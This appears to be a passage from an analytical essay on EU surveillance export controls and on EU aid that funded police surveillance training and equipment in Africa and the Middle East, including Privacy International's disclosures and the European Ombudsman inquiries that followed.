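The evidence fits the view that controls are weak better than the view that they can't work. To show that they can't work, a critic would need cases in which governments refused a licence and the buyer got equivalent equipment anyway. In Human Rights Watch's two main examples, governments approved the exports. The Polish ministry replied that it had examined the risk of human rights violations and found none. Omanovic's legal test would probably have led to a different conclusion, because a 2013 Rwandan law lets the authorities intercept communications for arbitrary reasons with little oversight.

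However, stricter wording alone would not be enough. British ministers already had to refuse licences where there was a clear risk of repression, which was a firmer rule than "take into account", but they used it only nine times in almost four years.

The sceptic's best reply is that the controls are deliberately weak. Most EU governments resisted the stronger version of the regulation, and the Commission told Human Rights Watch (2026) that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions. If countries with surveillance industries will only accept weak controls, it makes little practical difference whether strong ones would work. Publishing each decision with its product and destination would at least make approvals like Poland's visible without a freedom of information request. Human Rights Watch wants the Commission to make this change as part of its evaluation of the regulation,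 which was due to begin by September 2026.

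## The campaign against EU aid for surveillance

While EU governments argued over how strictly to license surveillance exports, the EU was using aid and security funds to pay for some of the same equipment abroad. In his July 2020 about:intel essay, Omanovic wrote that the European Parliament had sought human rights controls on phone interception tools, yet the EU had supplied such tools to border forces in Niger. Four months later, PI published a large set of documents on this kind of support, and Omanovic, as advocacy director, presented PI's case to the press.

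Privacy International's (PI's) *Surveillance Disclosures Show Urgent Need for Reforms to EU Aid Programmes* introduces hundreds of documents that PI obtained and three reports based on them, which cover police training, border control and biometric databases in West Africa. To get the documents, PI filed ten requests in September 2019 under the EU's access-to-documents laws and then negotiated with EU bodies for a year. On 10 November 2020, PI and 13 other organisations, including Statewatch and the Media Foundation for West Africa, wrote to Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, and three other members of the European Commission to demand reforms.

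### What CEPOL taught

The EU Agency for Law Enforcement Training (CEPOL), based in Budapest, trained some 29,000 officials in 2018. Police officers from member states teach its courses in neighbouring countries. One counter-terrorism partnership, worth just under €6.5 million, covered Algeria, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Tunisia and Turkey.

In April 2019 the programme trained 20 members of Algeria's National Gendarmerie, a rural police force. According to Privacy International's *Revealed*, the trainers recommended using fake social media profiles to gather intelligence. They told the officers to buy a separate SIM card for each account and to post often, including outside working hours, so that the accounts would look real. The training slides also covered tools for finding badly secured web pages and for intercepting traffic on Wi-Fi networks.

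Algeria was then going through mass protests that brought down its president, and networks of fake accounts later attacked democracy activists. PI acknowledged that it had no indication that anyone from the course ran those accounts. Computer Weekly's *EU aid funds used to train ‘unaccountable intelligence agencies’ in high-tech surveillance* was less careful, and claimed in a subheading that the course taught Algerian police "how to spread disinformation". The training PI described was about collecting information. Fake accounts created for that purpose could also be used to spread propaganda, but the slides did not teach this.

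In Morocco, trainers told 20 security agents to look after a fake Facebook profile like an "orchid". Another module covered extracting data from seized phones with tools made by MSAB and the Israeli company Cellebrite. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Spanish police gave a course on financial investigations that included a slide promoting malware. Tunisian officials learned about Britain's "proactive monitoring" of charities for terrorist financing, although the UN Human Rights Committee had criticised Tunisia for making it hard for civil society groups to register.

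Many of these techniques are routine for European police, and some of the software is free to download. PI objected that the trainees worked for agencies with weak legal limits and, in several countries, a record of spying on activists. The slides are good evidence of the training the EU paid for, but they don't show that any trainee later used a technique against a journalist or protester.

### Planned, funded or delivered

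The evidence on equipment varies more. Most of the money for it came from the EU Emergency Trust Fund for Africa (EUTFA), which the EU and its partners created in 2015 to address the causes of irregular migration. Privacy International's *Borders Without Borders* reports that the fund allocated €11.5 million in Niger for drones, cameras, surveillance software, a wiretapping centre and an IMSI catcher, a device that can monitor all the mobile phones in an area.

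Omanovic had written in July that the EU "has supplied" Niger with such tools, and the November letter (Privacy International, 2020) also said Niger had received them. But European Business Review's *EU criticised over surveillance aid in nations where privacy at risk* (2020) reported that it was unclear whether Niger had acquired the equipment yet. Omanovic's "has supplied" was therefore too strong for the public evidence, and "allocated" is the safest word.

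The evidence of delivery is stronger in the Bosnian case. PI reported that the country's State Investigation and Protection Agency had received a wiretapping system made by Ericsson, which the border police could also use under an agreement between the agencies. A fund for countries hoping to join the EU paid for the system.

In Ivory Coast, EUTFA put €30 million into a biometric identity system that Civipol, a French security company, was developing. One purpose given in the project's justification was to identify Ivorians in Europe and make it easier to organise their return. The coalition wrote in its letter that the system "is used" for this, but the stated purpose does not prove that deportations had already relied on it.

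| Recipient | Support | Sum | Stage by November 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Tunisia, Turkey | CEPOL counter-terrorism training | Just under €6.5 million | Courses under way since at least April 2019 |
| Niger | Drones, wiretapping centre, IMSI catcher and other equipment | €11.5 million | Funded, delivery unconfirmed |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Ericsson wiretapping system | Not stated | Delivered, according to PI |
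| Ivory Coast | Biometric identity system | €30 million | Funded, in development |
| Senegal | Biometric identity system | €28 million | Funded, in development |
| Libya | Patrol boats, vehicles, satellite radios | Over €42 million | Funded, delivery unconfirmed |
| Jordan | Border equipment, software, tools for "specialised investigation techniques" | €11 million | Funded before anyone had specified the equipment |

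The agreement for the Jordanian project left the equipment to be "defined at inception phase", after the EU had approved the money, so nobody could properly assess the equipment's risks before approval.

### What Omanovic wanted instead

Omanovic told Computer Weekly that people in these countries faced daily threats from unaccountable surveillance agencies, and that aid that should help them "risks doing the very opposite". He called the programmes "secretive and unacceptable", and said that failing to reform them would betray the purpose of aid and the EU's own values.

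In his about:intel essay, which has the fuller proposal, he wanted donors to stop supplying dangerous and unlawful capabilities and to export legal safeguards instead. He thought no donor should support powers such as bulk hacking and bulk interception. For vetting, he pointed to the Leahy Law, an American measure meant to stop aid to foreign agencies complicit in grave human rights abuses. He wanted legal assistance and human rights training, then a small part of security aid, to become the core of it. He noted that American security aid alone had grown from $5.7 billion in 2001 to nearly $20 billion in 2018.

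He offered the Leahy Law as a model but called it "ill-suited" without explaining why. One likely problem is that it bases vetting on an agency's past conduct, whereas the danger from an IMSI catcher also depends on the laws governing its use. Such vetting might well have stopped the aid to Libya's coast guard, but it would have done little about the identity system in Ivory Coast, where the main risk is what officials might do with the data later.

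The coalition addressed this gap in its letter by asking the EU to refuse all support for surveillance or identity systems in countries without a clear and effective legal framework. It also asked for risk assessments before any such support, more scrutiny by the European Parliament, an end to EUTFA when its term expired in 2020, and a new fund to help countries write and enforce privacy laws. PI signed the letter as an organisation, so the letter does not show which demands were Omanovic's.

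Omanovic considered conditions on aid one of the "easiest and most realistic" ways for governments to raise standards abroad. That seems optimistic for migration. The EU wanted Niger and Libya to stop people travelling north, which gave both governments bargaining power and made it hard for the EU to insist on new surveillance laws first. His case for exporting safeguards is stronger, because a law limiting surveillance would still apply if the government bought its next system elsewhere.

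### The case for the aid

PI accepted that people in many of the recipient countries faced serious security threats and had under-resourced public services. Police tracing a bomb-maker or a trafficking network need to know how to read phone records. CEPOL says one of its projects aims to disrupt terrorist networks and recruiters, and to help partner countries exchange information quickly. Civil registries also have uses unrelated to deportation, since people without papers may struggle to prove their age or nationality.

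On migration, the European Commission (2024) said its work in Libya saved lives at sea, relieved the suffering of migrants and broke the smugglers' business model, and argued that suspending assistance there was "unlikely to improve the situation". This is a reasonable argument for staying involved in Libya, but a weaker one for funding any particular boat or training course, because the Commission could pay for rescue and protection without equipping a force whose officers reportedly beat migrants.

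The Commission did not immediately respond to press questions about PI's disclosures in November 2020, but it had already answered PI privately. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact* summarises their exchange from September 2019 to June 2020. The Commission told PI that its civil registry programmes included a review of data protection law, but that it could not make partner countries adopt EU-standard laws before they received the software. It also had no mandate to monitor how a country used the tools after a project ended.

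The Commission later gave the Ombudsman a longer defence. It said that no rule required a human rights impact assessment before a project began, but that staff considered human rights from the start. It said its experts reviewed each proposal before a committee of donors voted on it. It added that national governments had the main responsibility for respecting rights, and that it could suspend funding if they failed to do so.

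The last two points are hard to reconcile with the first exchange. Threatening to suspend funding has little effect once the equipment has arrived and the project is over, and the Commission had said that it did not monitor how the equipment was used after that.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 19 October 2021 PI and five other organisations took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, whose office investigates maladministration by EU bodies but cannot force them to change. The others were Access Now, FIDH, the digital rights group Homo Digitalis, the sea rescue organisation Sea-Watch, and the Border Violence Monitoring Network. They complained about the Commission, CEPOL, the border agency Frontex and the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS). According to Access Now's *EU Facilitates Surveillance*, the six groups also sent a copy of the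 complaint to the European Data Protection Supervisor and urged it to carry out audits.

The complaint was narrower than Omanovic's proposal because an EU body could meet its demands and still send surveillance equipment. According to Privacy International's *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries*, the groups wanted the Ombudsman to confirm that EU bodies must assess human rights risks before transferring surveillance capabilities, and to rule that failing to do so was maladministration.

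The sources do not credit Omanovic with the complaint. Ilia Siatitsa, PI's acting legal director, and Ioannis Kouvakas, a senior legal officer, commented on it for PI in the groups' press statements.

O'Reilly opened an inquiry into EUTFA in November 2021 and decided the case on 28 November 2022. Her staff reviewed 20 projects. Only three of the planning documents they examined clearly identified a concrete human rights risk and proposed measures to reduce it. Most of the risk sections dealt with logistics. The donors' committee could have as little as five working days to study a proposal. The staff saw no evidence that anyone had consulted civil society in the countries concerned.

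She concluded that the Commission "was not able to demonstrate" a coherent and structured approach to assessing the projects' impact on human rights, and called this a serious shortcoming. The Commission thought its existing safeguards were sufficient, but she disagreed. She made no finding of maladministration and expressly did not address whether the EU should have transferred the surveillance capabilities at all. She also made a "suggestion for improvement" rather than a formal recommendation. She suggested that, for future trust fund projects, the Commission's guidelines should require a human rights assessment, with measures to reduce any harm, as a separate document or a distinct section of the plan.

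The complainants presented this as a bigger victory than it was. In the joint press release *EU Watchdog Finds Commission Failed to Protect Human Rights* (FIDH, 2022), Kouvakas called it a "landmark decision", and the groups urged the Commission to implement the Ombudsman's "recommendations". Homo Digitalis was more cautious and read O'Reilly's requests fairly. It welcomed an important first step but said that "some revised templates" would not provide accountability for violations.

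### Frontex and the diplomatic service

PI wrote to Frontex in March 2022 to ask how it checked that its work with non-EU countries respected human rights. Frontex did not reply. The six groups then filed separate complaints about Frontex and the EEAS, and O'Reilly opened inquiries into both that October, as Euronews (2022) reported.

One of the groups' main examples was a programme in which Frontex taught members of Libya's coastal security force how to take fingerprints, including from children, and how to use force when arresting people on board a vessel. The programme's risk assessment did not mention that the training might contribute to abuses, despite reports of Libyan authorities beating migrants at sea.

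Both inquiries ended with suggestions but no finding of maladministration. The EEAS case closed in November 2023. O'Reilly accepted "human rights due diligence", which the service recommends for its civilian missions, as an alternative to a full impact assessment, provided the method was similar. She found shortcomings in the guidelines, and her suggestions included assessing the impact at every stage of an activity and adding data protection provisions for information sharing.

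Frontex did somewhat better in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) assessed*, dated 8 December 2023. O'Reilly accepted the assessments by the agency's own Fundamental Rights Officer as a substitute. She asked Frontex to publish the procedure behind them, apply it consistently, and set criteria for when staff must consult the officer.

Frontex had classified that procedure, the assessments and its first reply to the inquiry as confidential, so the complainants could not check the evidence that had satisfied O'Reilly. She called the secrecy of the procedure "problematic".

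### EU practice since the complaints

Frontex made one change during the inquiry. It had trained units of analysts in several African countries to collect data on border crime and illegal crossings, and its rights officer had never assessed them. In November 2022, a month after the inquiry began, Frontex asked the officer to carry out an impact assessment of each unit. The timing suggests the complaint had an effect, though Frontex may have had other reasons.

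The European Court of Auditors' *The EU trust fund for Africa* (2024) credited the fund with an innovative approach to identifying human rights risks but found that it had not addressed them comprehensively. This separate investigation supported the conclusion the Ombudsman had reached two years earlier. The Commission accepted the auditors' recommendations. It agreed that by the end of 2025 it would systematically assess the level of risk when designing projects, write down a procedure for handling allegations of abuse, and record its reasons for continuing or suspending support. It also said that its existing procedures were "robust" and that it would add more detailed guidance and training.

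The Commission has been phasing out EUTFA, which is due to end in mid-2027, and now funds similar work through a larger instrument called NDICI-Global Europe. The coalition's 2020 letter asked for this move, but the EU was already planning the new instrument, so the change can't be credited to the letter. Outside monitors have checked EUTFA projects in Libya since 2020 and projects under the new instrument there since 2023.

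The same dispute soon arose over Tunisia. In September 2023 O'Reilly asked the Commission how it would protect human rights when funding migration control there, amid reports that Tunisian authorities were mistreating migrants. She later criticised the Commission for not telling the public how it had assessed the risks, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission failure to inform public*.

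None of the Ombudsman's three inquiries into surveillance aid covered CEPOL, although the original complaint had named it. CEPOL has continued to work with foreign police. Statewatch's *EU to provide training on covert techniques to abusive police forces* reports that Clare Daly, an Irish member of the European Parliament, asked about the risks of training a Libyan counter-terrorism team that she said was known for torturing political opponents. Catherine de Bolle, the director of the EU police agency Europol, replied that there was "a complete framework in place" for assessing human rights and that officials looked at each country individually. The Commission had given the Ombudsman a similar assurance about EUTFA.
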